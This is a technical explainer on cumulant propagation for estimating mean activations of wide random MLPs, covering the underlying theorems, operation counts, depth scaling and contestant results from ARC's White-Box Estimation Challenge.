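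The method comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which tries to formalize a kind of guesswork common in mathematics. For example, to estimate how many twin primes there are, number theorists treat "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent events, then correct for any connection they know of. The presumption of independence is the default of estimating $\mathbb{E}[XY]$ as $\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$ when we know nothing about how $X$ and $Y$ are related.

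They tried the idea on arithmetic circuits, which are computations built from additions and multiplications, with independent standard Gaussian inputs. The simplest algorithm, mean propagation, estimates the mean of every intermediate value and multiplies means wherever the circuit multiplies values. It handles sums correctly, but for an input $z$ it estimates the mean of $z^2$ as 0 when the true mean is 1.

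Covariance propagation also keeps the covariance $\sigma_{ij}$ of every pair of intermediate values. The mean of a product $x_ix_j$ is then exactly $\mu_i\mu_j+\sigma_{ij}$. The product's covariance with a third value $x_k$ depends on a third-order cumulant, which the algorithm doesn't have. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the three values are jointly Gaussian, which makes that cumulant zero and leaves

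$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_ix_j,\,x_k)=\mu_i\,\sigma_{jk}+\mu_j\,\sigma_{ik}.$$

For the circuit $(z_1+z_2)(1+z_2)$, mean propagation gives $0\times1=0$. Covariance propagation adds the covariance of the two factors, which is 1, and so gives the correct mean of 1. Cumulant propagation extends this by keeping all joint cumulants up to a chosen order and assuming the rest are zero.

A circuit with many gates has very many covariances, so Christiano and colleagues also tried keeping only selected ones. This can produce impossible answers, such as a negative mean square. Suppose $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ all equal the same standard Gaussian, and we keep the covariances of $X_1$ with the other two but set the covariance of $X_2$ and $X_3$ to zero. The estimated mean square of $X_2+X_3-X_1$ is then $3-2-2=-1$.

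In 2022 there was also no standard for how accurate an estimate should be. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposed one. An estimator given the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times should have a squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of one run, which is what sampling achieves in that time. The estimator should also be "mechanistic", an informal term that roughly means it deduces the answer from the network's structure instead of generalizing from random examples. By then ARC had a version of cumulant propagation for random MLPs that competed with sampling in experiments, along with a proof sketch.

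In 2026, Wu and colleagues published the full proof and a faster version of the algorithm. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the overall method is still the one from 2022, but several new details are essential for keeping the error small. ARC's researchers say they found those details only because they were trying to beat sampling.

### The algorithm for K = 1

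With $K=1$, the algorithm keeps a mean $\mu_i$ for each neuron and a single number $v$, the average variance of the neurons in a layer. For a standard Gaussian input, every $\mu_i$ starts at 0 and $v$ starts at 1. Each hidden layer then takes four steps:

1. Replace the vector $\mu$ with $W\mu$.
2. Give pre-activation $i$ the variance $\sigma_i^2=v\sum_jW_{ij}^2$, as if the incoming activations were uncorrelated and all had variance $v$.
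3. Let $Y_i$ be a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and compute $a_i=\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y_i)]$ and $b_i=\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y_i)^2]$.
4. Set $\mu_i$ to $a_i$, and set $v$ to the average of $b_i-a_i^2$ over the layer.

The output layer has no nonlinear function, so the algorithm multiplies $\mu$ by the last weight matrix and returns the result.

For ReLU, step 3 has closed formulas. The mean $a_i$ is the zeroth Hermite coefficient from the previous section, and

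$$b_i=(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2)\,\Phi(\mu_i/\sigma_i)+\mu_i\sigma_i\,g(\mu_i/\sigma_i).$$

At the second layer of a wide network, these steps reproduce the 0.64 + 1.36 split from Luther and Seung's formula, but they also give the actual mean of each neuron in this network.

### The algorithm for K = 2

With $K=2$, a full covariance matrix $\Sigma$ replaces the single number $v$. It starts as the identity matrix. The steps for each hidden layer are:

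1. Replace $\mu$ with $W\mu$ and $\Sigma$ with $W\Sigma W^\top$.
2. Compute $a_i$ and $b_i$ as before, using $\sigma_i^2=\Sigma_{ii}$. Also compute the first Hermite coefficient, $c_i=\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y_i)(Y_i-\mu_i)]/\sigma_i^2$. For ReLU this is $\Phi(\mu_i/\sigma_i)$.
3. Set $\mu_i$ to $a_i$ and $\Sigma_{ii}$ to $b_i-a_i^2$. For $i\ne j$, multiply $\Sigma_{ij}$ by $c_ic_j$.

Combining exact variances with first-term covariances never produces negative mean squares like those in the 2022 example. Multiplying each entry $\Sigma_{ij}$ by $c_ic_j$, including the diagonal, would give a valid covariance matrix. The combined method replaces each diagonal entry $c_i^2\sigma_i^2$ of that matrix with the exact variance $b_i-a_i^2$, which is never smaller, and increasing the diagonal of a valid covariance matrix keeps it valid.

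The width-2 network from the first section shows what a Gaussian approximation gets wrong. Its second-layer neuron was

$$z=0.9\,\max(x_1+x_2,0)+0.4\,\max(x_1-x_2,0).$$

Applying a ReLU to $z$ changes nothing, because $z$ is never negative, so the mean stays at 0.733. With $K=1$ or $K=2$, the algorithm computes the correct mean and variance of $z$, which are 0.733 and 0.661. But a Gaussian with this mean and variance is negative 18% of the time. The ReLU would raise those negative values to zero, so the estimated mean is 0.815, which is 11% too high.

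### What K = 3 and K = 4 add

With $K=3$, the estimated means include skewness and kurtosis corrections, computed from the third-order cumulants and the fourth-order trace, and the estimated covariances include the second term of their series. In the width-2 example, $z$ has a skewness of 1.36. The skewness correction lowers the estimate by 0.044 and the kurtosis correction by another 0.003, giving 0.768, which more than halves the error.

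With $K=4$, the algorithm also keeps the entire fourth-order array. It needs no extra trace from order five because the fifth-order cumulants are small enough to drop.

The price is a linear step that takes on the order of $n^4$ operations for $K=3$ and $n^5$ for $K=4$.

### The factorized version

Most of this work is unnecessary because the third-order array is zero at the input and each nonlinear step adds terms built mainly from covariances. For example, the V-shaped diagram contributes products $C_{ij}C_{ik}$, which can be computed from only the $n^2$ entries of the covariance matrix.

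Wu and colleagues therefore store the third-order cumulants as three matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$, each with $n$ rows and $J$ columns:

$$\kappa[x_i,x_j,x_k]=\sum_{m=1}^{J}A_{im}\,B_{jm}\,D_{km},$$

averaged over the orderings of $i$, $j$ and $k$. The products $C_{ij}C_{ik}$ fit this form with $n$ columns, if we take $A$ to be the identity matrix and $B=D=C$. To apply the weight matrix, the algorithm replaces $A$, $B$ and $D$ with $WA$, $WB$ and $WD$, which takes on the order of $n^2J$ operations. It never writes out the full array.

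Each nonlinear step appends $6n$ new columns, so there are $6n\ell$ of them after $\ell$ layers. With four hidden layers of width 256, that makes 6,144 columns. The total computation for $K=3$ falls from order $n^4L$ to order $n^3L^2$ without changing the final estimate. The extra factor of $L$ arises because later layers process the columns from all the earlier ones. A similar factorization saves a factor of $n$ for every $K\ge3$.

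### The augmented version

The basic algorithm discards everything of order $K+1$ and above, apart from the full trace when $K$ is odd. The augmented version keeps some of this information in the form of partial sums. For $K=3$, it keeps the $n\times n$ matrix with entries

$$\sum_i\kappa[x_i,x_i,x_j,x_k],$$

whereas the basic version keeps only the sum of its diagonal entries. For $K=2$, it keeps the $n$ numbers $\sum_i\kappa[x_i,x_i,x_j]$ and the full trace of the fourth-order cumulants.

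These sums contain the largest part of what the basic version leaves out, and multiplying a matrix or vector by $W$ takes much less computation than multiplying a full array. Keeping the sums reduces the error by a constant factor but doesn't change how it scales with $n$. Wu and colleagues also combine the two modifications in a factorized augmented version.

### Why the squared error is of order $n^{-K}$

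The proof shows that if every estimated cumulant in one layer has an error of order at most $n^{-K/2}$, so does every estimated cumulant in the next. The squared errors are therefore of order at most $n^{-K}$.

The algorithm drops cumulants of order above $K$. By the bounds given earlier, the mean square of an order-$r$ cumulant is at most of order $n^{1-r}$, or $n^{2-r}$ if every neuron appears an even number of times. When $K$ is even, $K+1$ is odd, so some neuron in each cumulant of order $K+1$ must appear an odd number of times, and the smaller bound gives $n^{-K}$. At order $K+2$, even the larger bound gives $n^{-K}$. When $K$ is odd, some cumulants of order $K+1$ have mean squares as large as $n^{1-K}$, but the extra trace accounts for their main contribution.

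In the nonlinear step, the diagram formula gives each activation cumulant as a sum of products of pre-activation cumulants and Hermite coefficients. Replacing the true values with estimates changes each product by terms that contain at least one error as a factor. The other factors don't grow with $n$, so the change is at most of order $n^{-K/2}$. The diagrams that the algorithm omits are also at most of this order.

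The linear step adds up $n$ errors for each mean, and it might seem that they could accumulate. Let $\Delta_j$ be the error in the mean of activation $j$. The error in the next layer's mean is $\sum_jW_{ij}\Delta_j$. The $\Delta_j$ depend only on earlier weights, so the new weights are independent of them, and the cross terms vanish when we average over $W$:

$$\mathbb{E}_W\Big[\Big(\sum_jW_{ij}\Delta_j\Big)^2\Big]=\frac2n\sum_j\Delta_j^2.$$

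The right side is twice the average squared error in the previous layer, so multiplying by $W$ does not change the power of $n$ in the error. A longer version of this calculation covers the higher-order cumulants.

The input cumulants are exact, so the bound holds at the input and continues to hold through any fixed number of layers. The proof needs a fixed depth because the bound's constant factor can grow at every layer.

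### Two theorems about running time

Wu and colleagues state their two theorems in terms of a target error $\varepsilon$. Both theorems assume a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions, and independent Gaussian weights with variance $2/n$. The target error may depend on the width $n$, but it must be at most 1 and cannot shrink faster than every power of $1/n$.

The first theorem covers the basic algorithm. As $n\to\infty$, the mean squared error for each output neuron, averaged over networks, is $O(\varepsilon^2)$, and the running time is

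$$O\Big(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

This matches Monte Carlo sampling up to a constant factor.

The second theorem covers the factorized algorithm and adds the condition $\varepsilon^2=O(1/n^2)$. The error bound is the same, but the running time falls to

$$O\Big(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\Big),$$

which is faster than sampling by a factor of $n$. Both comparisons assume ordinary matrix multiplication, not the asymptotically faster methods that exist in theory.

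The algorithm uses the smallest whole number $K$ for which $n^{-K}\le\varepsilon^2$, so $n^{K-1}$ is less than $1/\varepsilon^2$. The basic algorithm takes on the order of $n^{K+1}$ operations, which is less than $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. For $K\ge3$, the factorized algorithm takes on the order of $n^K$ operations, which is less than $n/\varepsilon^2$.

These bounds describe the least favorable tolerances, where rounding $K$ up to a whole number wastes the most work. If $\varepsilon^2$ is exactly $n^{-K}$, sampling needs $n^K$ forward passes, or on the order of $n^{K+2}$ operations. The basic algorithm is then faster than sampling by a factor of $n$, and the factorized algorithm by a factor of $n^2$ for $K\ge3$.

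The second theorem needs the extra condition because factorizing does not help when $K=2$. For example, when $\varepsilon^2=n^{-1.5}$, $K=1$ is not accurate enough, and $K=2$ takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, more than the $n^{2.5}$ that the theorem would otherwise allow.

The lower limit on $\varepsilon$ keeps $K$ from growing with the width, but it also means the theorems do not cover a network of fixed width as the tolerance goes to zero. At fixed width, sampling eventually reaches any accuracy, and whether a sample-free method can match it is an open problem. For ReLU, which is not a polynomial, the evidence comes from experiments.

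### Counting operations at width 256

Asymptotic statements hide constants, which matter at realistic widths. Wu and colleagues give the operation count of each version for ReLU networks as a polynomial in $n$ and $L$. For $K=2$, the leading term is $7n^3L$. With $n=256$ and $L=4$, that is

$$7\times256^3\times4\approx4.7\times10^8$$

operations. A forward pass multiplies a vector by five $256\times256$ matrices, which takes $5\times2\times256^2\approx655{,}000$ operations if we count additions and multiplications separately. The leading term therefore costs as much as about 720 forward passes, and the next term, $26n^2L$, adds another 10. So $K=2$ beats sampling in this network only if its variance-normalized error is below about 1/730.

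The table gives the same calculation for other values of $K$, using the two largest terms of each polynomial.

| $K$ | Basic version | Forward passes | Factorized version | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4n^2L+66nL$ | 2 | same | 2 |
| 2 | $7n^3L+26n^2L$ | 730 | same | 730 |
| 3 | $\tfrac73n^4L+252n^3L$ | 87,000 | $30n^3L^2+39n^3L$ | 16,000 |
| 4 | $\tfrac54n^5L+224n^4L$ | 14 million | $24n^4L^2+\tfrac{79}{3}n^4L$ | 3.2 million |

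Factorizing reduces the computation by a factor of about 5 at both $K=3$ and $K=4$. The reduction is far less than 256 because the factorized polynomials have larger coefficients and an extra factor of $L$.

The second terms are significant at this width. In the basic version with $K=3$, the term $252n^3L$ accounts for about 30% of the total. Much of the extra work comes from the nonlinear step, where the algorithm evaluates many diagrams entry by entry. Augmenting also takes a lot of computation. The factorized augmented version needs about as much computation as 57,000 forward passes at $K=3$ and 34 million at $K=4$.

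### Experiments on mean estimation

Wu and colleagues tested all four versions on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, with $K$ from 1 to 4. They measured the error over all output neurons and five random seeds. They estimated the true means by running each network on $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) random inputs, which gives these reference values a variance-normalized error of about $6\times10^{-11}$.

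Sampling error is inversely proportional to cost, so a gain of 100 means that sampling would need 100 times as many operations to reach the same mean squared error. At width 256, the results for the factorized and factorized augmented versions were:

| Hidden layers | Result compared with Monte Carlo sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Gain of around 1,000 |
| 4 | Gain of around 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once $K$ reaches 4 |

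The algorithm is exact for networks with one hidden layer. With four hidden layers, its best versions outperformed sampling at computational budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The theorems imply that at any fixed depth, including eight layers, the algorithm would regain its advantage if the network were wide enough. However, they don't give the required width, and they strictly apply only to polynomial activations.

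Quasi-Monte Carlo improves on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. In networks with two hidden layers, cumulant propagation is still well ahead of it. With four hidden layers, the best quasi-Monte Carlo results would cancel the smallest gains from cumulant propagation.

Wu and colleagues repeated the tests at width 256 with GELU and tanh, and got results qualitatively similar to those for ReLU. The tanh networks had random biases with variance 0.111 and weights with variance $2.025/n$ after the first layer, a standard choice that keeps signals stable with depth. Biases require almost no change to the algorithm, which adds them to the means after each matrix multiplication. The tanh result is useful evidence because tanh is bounded, unlike ReLU, GELU and the non-constant polynomials in the proofs.

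### Narrow networks

At small widths the algorithm performs poorly, especially in deeper networks. Some variance-normalized errors were above 10, more than ten times the error of running the network once on a random input. Increasing $K$ adds terms to the expansion, which can increase the error because the higher cumulants of a narrow network are not small. Adding terms to the Edgeworth series can also increase its error.

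One can make a sampling estimate more accurate by drawing more samples, but the only comparable option in cumulant propagation is to raise $K$. Each increase of $K$ by one multiplies the computation by roughly $n$ and might not improve the accuracy. Cumulant propagation also has no built-in error estimate, whereas the spread of a set of samples shows how uncertain their average is.

### Operation counts and actual running time

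The gains above are in arithmetic operations. On Nvidia B200 processors, the algorithm generally compared less well with sampling in running time, though it still beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the algorithm is often slower than sampling in practice. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a small fraction of the operations, which they implemented inefficiently in Python and which take up most of the time. Sampling consists almost entirely of large matrix multiplications, which existing hardware and software handle very well.

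The code computes all the duplicate entries in each array of cumulants, but the published operation counts include only the work that a program without this redundancy would do. For the linear step of the basic version at $K=4$, the code performs more than six times as many operations as the published count. This difference should matter less for the factorized version at $K=3$, which never builds the full third-order array.

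Wu and colleagues used the software library PyTorch, whose standard operation counter ignores entry-by-entry arithmetic. They added this arithmetic to the count, which raises the reported number of operations much more for cumulant propagation than for sampling. They expect a better implementation to bring running times closer to the operation counts, particularly for wide networks, but they have not built one.

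## What happens to the method as networks get deeper

The theorems about cumulant propagation assume a fixed depth, so they don't cover what happens when the network gets deeper at the same width. In practice, the method gets worse quickly as depth increases. At width 256, it is about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but it has no clear advantage for networks with 32 hidden layers.

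### The conjectured error

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the variance-normalized error is at most

$$c_K\Big(\frac Ln\Big)^K,$$

where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. Doubling the depth would then do as much damage as halving the width. The same ratio $L/n$ controls how far a network is from Gaussian when we average over weights.

The conjecture rests on a heuristic analysis and one plot. At width 256, the error of the basic algorithm grew roughly as $L^K$ in the deeper networks. Wu and colleagues drew lines with the predicted slopes through the points for the deepest networks, which is a looser test than fitting the slopes to the data.

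Cipo, a contestant in ARC's public contest, did fit them in *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, using 30 networks of width 256 and depths from 8 to 32. The error grew like $L^{2.69}$ for $K=3$ (95% interval 2.45–2.94) and $L^{4.13}$ for $K=4$ (3.94–4.36). These exponents are close to the conjectured 3 and 4, although the first interval narrowly excludes 3. Another contestant, hyojun_kwon, found that the growth sped up with depth. According to the forum survey *A technique census of Phase 1*, the $K=3$ error rose by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 over successive doublings of the depth, where $L^3$ would give 8 each time.

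For $K\ge2$, the squared error grows faster than linearly in $L$, probably in part because the cumulants that the algorithm drops get larger with depth. It would grow linearly if every layer added an independent error of the same size and later layers passed it on unchanged. In *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation*, pscamillo (2026) measured an average excess kurtosis that rose steadily from 0 to 0.40 over 32 layers.

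Sampling doesn't have this problem, because its variance-normalized error is $1/N$ at any depth. In a ReLU network, its absolute error also falls with depth, along with the variance over inputs. At width 256, the variance of one forward pass is 0.68 after the first ReLU layer and about 0.04 after the 32nd.

The conjecture accounts for the result at eight hidden layers, where $K=4$ did worse than sampling. Going from four hidden layers to eight should multiply the $K=4$ error by $2^4=16$. It also doubles the number of forward passes that sampling can run with the same computation, from 3.2 million to 6.4 million, because the factorized algorithm's computation grows like $L^2$ and a forward pass's grows like $L$. The advantage over sampling should therefore fall by a factor of about 32, so a gain of 10 to 100 would become 0.3 to 3. For $K=2$, the same change in depth reduces the advantage by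 a factor of only 4 or 5.

As in narrow networks, adding an order can also increase the error itself. Raising $K$ by one multiplies the conjectured bound by $(c_{K+1}/c_K)(L/n)$, which is greater than 1 once $L/n$ is large enough. Cipo's figures imply that at width 256 and 32 layers, raising $K$ from 3 to 4 still reduced the error to 44% of its previous value. But it took a few hundred times as much computation, which would have cut the error of sampling a few hundredfold. If the fitted slopes continued, $K=4$ would become less accurate than $K=3$ at a little under 60 layers.

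### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC ran its contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Contestants wrote programs to solve the estimation problem described earlier for random ReLU networks. Only the mean activations in the last layer count towards the ranking. The contest networks have no weight matrix after that layer, which ARC says makes essentially no difference.

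The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used, and lower is better. The fraction has a floor, which contestants report as 10% in Phase 1, although AIcrowd's general description gives 50%. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, its estimate for every neuron in that network is set to zero. For plain sampling above the floor, the number of samples doesn't affect the score, because doubling it halves the mean squared error and doubles the fraction of the budget used.

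| Round | Width × hidden layers | $L/n$ | Budget in operations | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 × 8 | 1/32 | $6.8\times10^{10}$ | 65,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 × 32 | 1/8 | $2.72\times10^{11}$ | 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 × 16 | 1/64 | $2.2\times10^{12}$ | 65,536 |

The first two budgets come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), though the general description lists a warm-up budget half as large. The third comes from AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). In every round, the budget was enough for about 65,000 forward passes.

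Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. AIcrowd decides the prizes by running each team's chosen program again on new networks, not by the public leaderboard. It promised a report on the final results and methods, which does not seem to be public as of early December 2026. The measurements that follow are the contestants' own, from the public leaderboard or their own tests.

### Cumulant methods against sampling at 32 layers

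With the whole Phase 1 budget, plain sampling has a mean squared error of about $6.5\times10^{-7}$. In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026) ran ARC's code with $K=2$ on 40 contest networks and got an error of $6.3\times10^{-5}$, nearly 100 times as much.

Contestants got different results for $K=3$. In Cipo's results, its error was about 13 times that of full-budget sampling. pscamillo ran ARC's code on 12 networks and got an error of $4.6\times10^{-5}$, about 70 times that of full-budget sampling. hyojun_kwon found that the gain from $K=3$ fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where the algorithm was unstable. This is closer to pscamillo's result. Instability might explain the different results, since a few networks with large errors can dominate an average.

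In these comparisons, sampling uses the entire budget, whereas $K=2$ uses only a small part of it. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) compares a simple analytic baseline with plain sampling at about the same number of operations, which allows twice as many samples as there are neurons in a layer. At 256 × 32, the median error ratio was 1.04, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 1.38, so the two methods were about equally accurate. This fits the earlier figure of $6.3\times10^{-5}$ for $K=2$. Dividing the variance of one forward pass, about 0.04, by that figure gives roughly 650, the number of random samples needed to match the accuracy of $K=2$. The matched sampler had 512.

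The break-even depth, where the baseline and the matched sampler have equal errors, rose with width. The conjecture predicts how fast. Sampling with $2n$ inputs has a variance-normalized error of $1/(2n)$, and setting this equal to $c_2(L/n)^2$ gives

$$L=\sqrt{\frac{n}{2c_2}}.$$

Fixing the constant so that the break-even depth is 32 at width 256 gives the right-hand column below.

| Width | Break-even depth measured by jamesrahenry | Square-root prediction |
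|---|---|---|
| 64 | below 24 | 16 |
| 128 | about 24 | 23 |
| 256 | about 32 | 32 (fixed) |
| 512 | 32 to 48 | 45 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more | 64 |

The measurements are coarse, but they all fit the square-root law. The factorized algorithm with $K=3$ follows the same law, because its error grows like $(L/n)^3$ and the matching number of samples grows like $nL$. Increasing the width therefore helps only if the depth grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. If depth and width grow in proportion, sampling eventually performs better.

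### How an error travels through the layers

Henry tested whether the final error comes mainly from the last step or from earlier ones. Given the true mean and covariance entering the 32nd layer, one step of the $K=2$ algorithm had an error of $1.16\times10^{-6}$. The full calculation, which uses its own estimates throughout, had an error 52 times as large. jamesrahenry reports that another contestant, trim_qewas, attributed 95% of the error at each layer to error from the layer before.

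A short calculation shows why old errors fade so slowly. If the estimated mean activations in one layer have small errors, multiplying by the next weight matrix doubles the errors' mean square, as in the proof of the error bound. The ReLU then multiplies each error by the fraction of inputs on which its neuron is active.

When every neuron has mean zero, this fraction is one half, so the mean squared error changes by a factor of $2\times\tfrac14=\tfrac12$. In deep layers, most neurons are active on nearly all inputs or on almost none. The fraction is then close to 1 for half of the neurons and close to 0 for the rest, and the factor approaches $2\times\tfrac12=1$. In the infinite-width limit it equals

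$$1-\frac{\arccos r}{\pi},$$

where $r$ is the layer's correlation from the kernel recursion. This gives 0.74 at the fifth layer and about 0.93 at the 32nd. hyojun_kwon also reported a factor close to 1. Errors from early layers therefore survive to the end, while each new layer adds its own.

pscamillo found almost no correlation, only 0.037, between a neuron's error and the error of the neuron in the same position one layer later. That is what a random weight matrix should produce, since it mixes the errors of all the neurons. The total squared error was highly predictable from the layer before.

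One might expect to improve the estimate by replacing some of its intermediate values with the true ones. Henry tried this at every layer, with mixed results:

| Quantity reset to its true value | Final mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | $6.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| Means | $1.6\times10^{-6}$ |
| Variances | $1.8\times10^{-4}$ |
| All covariances | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ |

Correcting the means removed nearly all the error, but correcting the variances tripled it. Henry attributes this to errors that partly cancel. If an error in the means raises the final estimate by 3 units and an error in the variances lowers it by 2, the estimate is off by 1. Removing only the variance error leaves it off by 3.

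Tuning makes this cancellation stronger, because contestants chose the constants to offset the estimator's other errors. In trim_qewas's tuned estimator, substituting the true variances made the result 8.5 times worse. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, trained an estimator with a learned correction to the second moments and also found that replacing the corrected values with the true ones increased the error.

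It is less clear whether true third and fourth cumulants help. Henry used them to correct the mean at each step. This reduced the error of a single step from $2.7\times10^{-6}$ to $1.5\times10^{-8}$ but raised the error of the full calculation from $6.3\times10^{-5}$ to $8.8\times10^{-5}$. Pepper put each neuron's true skewness and kurtosis into a similar formula, and the final error fell from $1.1\times10^{-4}$ to $2.1\times10^{-7}$.

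A third contestant, amalgonim, traced several failures to a sign error in the skewness term. For a neuron with a positive mean, positive skewness lowers the mean activation, as the Hermite coefficient $\widehat\phi_3=-\alpha g(\alpha)/\sigma^2$ implies. In amalgonim's tests with the right sign, a correction at the final layer improved the estimate about tenfold, but corrections inside the running calculation still made it worse. This agrees with Henry's result but leaves Pepper's unexplained.

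Two kinds of repair did work. Henry fitted corrections to the estimator's flawed intermediate values, which accounted for the cancellation and reduced the error by a factor of about 8. These corrections need skewness and kurtosis estimates from 4,096 random samples, so the method relies partly on sampling. pscamillo only multiplied the final output by 0.992. The $K=2$ algorithm overestimates mean activations by an amount that grows over the layers and then levels off. The multiplication cut the error to a third on networks not used to choose the factor, and it also beat $K=3$ on pscamillo's 12 test networks. The overestimate is consistent with the positive kurtosis, which lowers the mean of a ReLU, but pscamillo could not derive the value 0.992.

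### Compressing the fourth cumulant

Tracking fourth-order cumulants in full is far too expensive for the contest. With $K=3$, ARC's algorithm reduces them to one number, the full trace. Cipo, working for Team Puffi, kept more information by approximating them as

$$\kappa[x_i,x_j,x_k,x_l]\approx\sum_{a,b=1}^{p}\Lambda_{ab}\big(B^a_{ij}B^b_{kl}+B^a_{ik}B^b_{jl}+B^a_{il}B^b_{jk}\big),\qquad p\le4.$$

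Each mode $B^a$ is a symmetric $n\times n$ matrix that the algorithm recomputes at every layer, and $\Lambda$ is a small matrix of coefficients. ARC's approximation has the same form, with the identity matrix as its only mode. The algorithm works directly with these matrices, so it never builds the array of $n^4$ entries.

The formula comes from cosmology, where a fluctuation larger than the surveyed region changes the covariance measured inside it. Suppose a Gaussian has covariance $C+sB$, where $s$ is random with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. Averaging over $s$ gives a distribution whose fourth cumulant is exactly $\tau^2(B_{ij}B_{kl}+B_{ik}B_{jl}+B_{il}B_{jk})$. Averaging a layer over its weights gives the same kind of mixture. For one fixed network the mixture is only an approximation, and Cipo allows $\Lambda$ to have negative eigenvalues, which no actual mixture could produce.

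Cipo fitted $\Lambda$ on other networks and froze it before testing. The estimator has other fitted parts, including a small neural network that corrects drift in the means, so its accuracy comes only partly from the cumulant formula. But jamesrahenry reports that switching off the fourth-order part nearly tripled the error.

The table uses Cipo's results on 30 networks at 256 × 32, with errors relative to plain sampling at the full budget.

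| Method | Error relative to plain sampling | Computation, in budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Factorized, $K=3$ | 13 | 0.37 |
| Factorized, $K=4$ | 5.7 | about 100 |
| Compressed fourth cumulant | 2.9 | 0.50 |
| Structured sampling | 0.37 | 1 |

The compressed estimator's error was 77% lower than that of $K=3$ (95% interval 69–83%) and 48% lower than that of $K=4$ (30–59%), and it used around 1/200 of the compute of $K=4$. Its error also grew more slowly with depth, as $L^{2.21}$, but was still about eight times that of structured sampling.

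Pepper reached a similar conclusion with a different design. Carrying the third-order array without factorizing it would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the budget, so Pepper kept only one $n\times n$ slice and trained a network to supply the rest. The final error was $1.5\times10^{-5}$, well above the error from sampling.

### Structured point sets and hybrids

Structured sampling still runs the network, but on carefully chosen inputs. Because the output of a ReLU network without biases scales with its input, the mean output is the average length of an input times the average output over all directions. The average length has an exact formula, so only the average over directions needs estimating, and evenly spread directions give a better estimate than random ones.

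skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used 66,048 directions from a construction called a Kerdock set. It consists of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions, together with their opposites. Any two directions from different sets have a dot product of $\pm1/16$, so no two of them are close. The average over these directions is exact for every polynomial of degree 5 or less. The final error was $2.4\times10^{-7}$, and the score, which also rewards saved computation, was 4.2 times better than that of plain sampling.

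Fixed point sets may have little room for improvement. jamesrahenry reports a proof by kaileh57 that, for 32 layers in the infinite-width limit, no fixed set of this size with non-negative weights can reduce the expected error by more than about 0.02%. Contestants disagree about how much it helps to include the 129th set of directions. Team Puffi measured a 19% reduction in error, and ely2sh measured about 1%.

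The best hybrids use cumulants to correct a sampler. Suppose cumulant propagation gives an accurate mean at layer 9. If the samples' average there differs from that mean, the samples are slightly unrepresentative, and one can estimate how much of the difference reaches the output and subtract it. Team Puffi cut its sampling error by 17.6% this way, with a 95% interval of 8% to 26%. hyojun_kwon measured a 2.4-fold gain from a correction at layer 6.

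How well the correction works depends on how accurate the analytic mean is. When mliston supplied nearly exact means, the correction worked better the deeper the layer where it was applied, and at layer 24 it removed 45% of the error. The trend reversed when the means came from cumulant propagation.

Where the analytic part goes also matters. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes an entry that sampled through the first 31 layers and calculated the last one analytically. According to the earlier census, the entry scored worse than plain unbiased samplers with structured inputs.

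### A wider and shallower network

AIcrowd reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, which reduced $L/n$ by a factor of eight. They said they did this to make cumulant methods more competitive.

Cumulant methods did far better. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a factorized $K=3$ estimator that ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard. ARC's own version would have taken 3.7 times the budget, mostly because third-order cumulants created in early layers have to be carried through all the later layers. Dropping the older cumulants raised the error at least sixfold. But after several matrix multiplications, these cumulants lie close to a much smaller set of directions, so 504aldo was able to compress them. This saved about a quarter of the computation and raised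 the error by less than 5%.

504aldo also added a simple fourth-order approximation, in which the main off-diagonal part is the covariance matrix multiplied by one number per layer. This halved the error. Another contestant tested the same approximation on a different part of the fourth cumulant and found that it fitted almost perfectly at layer 1 but hardly at all by layer 15. 504aldo replied that the two of them had measured different quantities, and reported a good fit from layer 3 onwards for the quantity that the estimator uses.

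The final version had an error of $2.1\times10^{-8}$ using a quarter of the budget, and it scored about 200 times better than plain sampling. Part of this advantage came from a fast matrix multiplication method that a sampler could also use, and without it the score was about 150 times better. Structured sampling would narrow the gap, but Team Puffi's best Phase 1 sampler scored only about seven times better than plain sampling.

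Comparing the two phases roughly tests the conjecture in both width and depth. Full-budget sampling used about 65,000 forward passes in both phases, so errors relative to it are measured on the same scale.

| Method | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 | Improvement | Predicted by $(L/n)^K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K=2$ | 97 | 3.3 | 30-fold | 64-fold |
| $K=3$, Cipo's Phase 1 figure | 13 | 0.04 | 350-fold | 512-fold |
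| $K=3$, pscamillo's Phase 1 figure | 70 | 0.04 | 1,900-fold | 512-fold |

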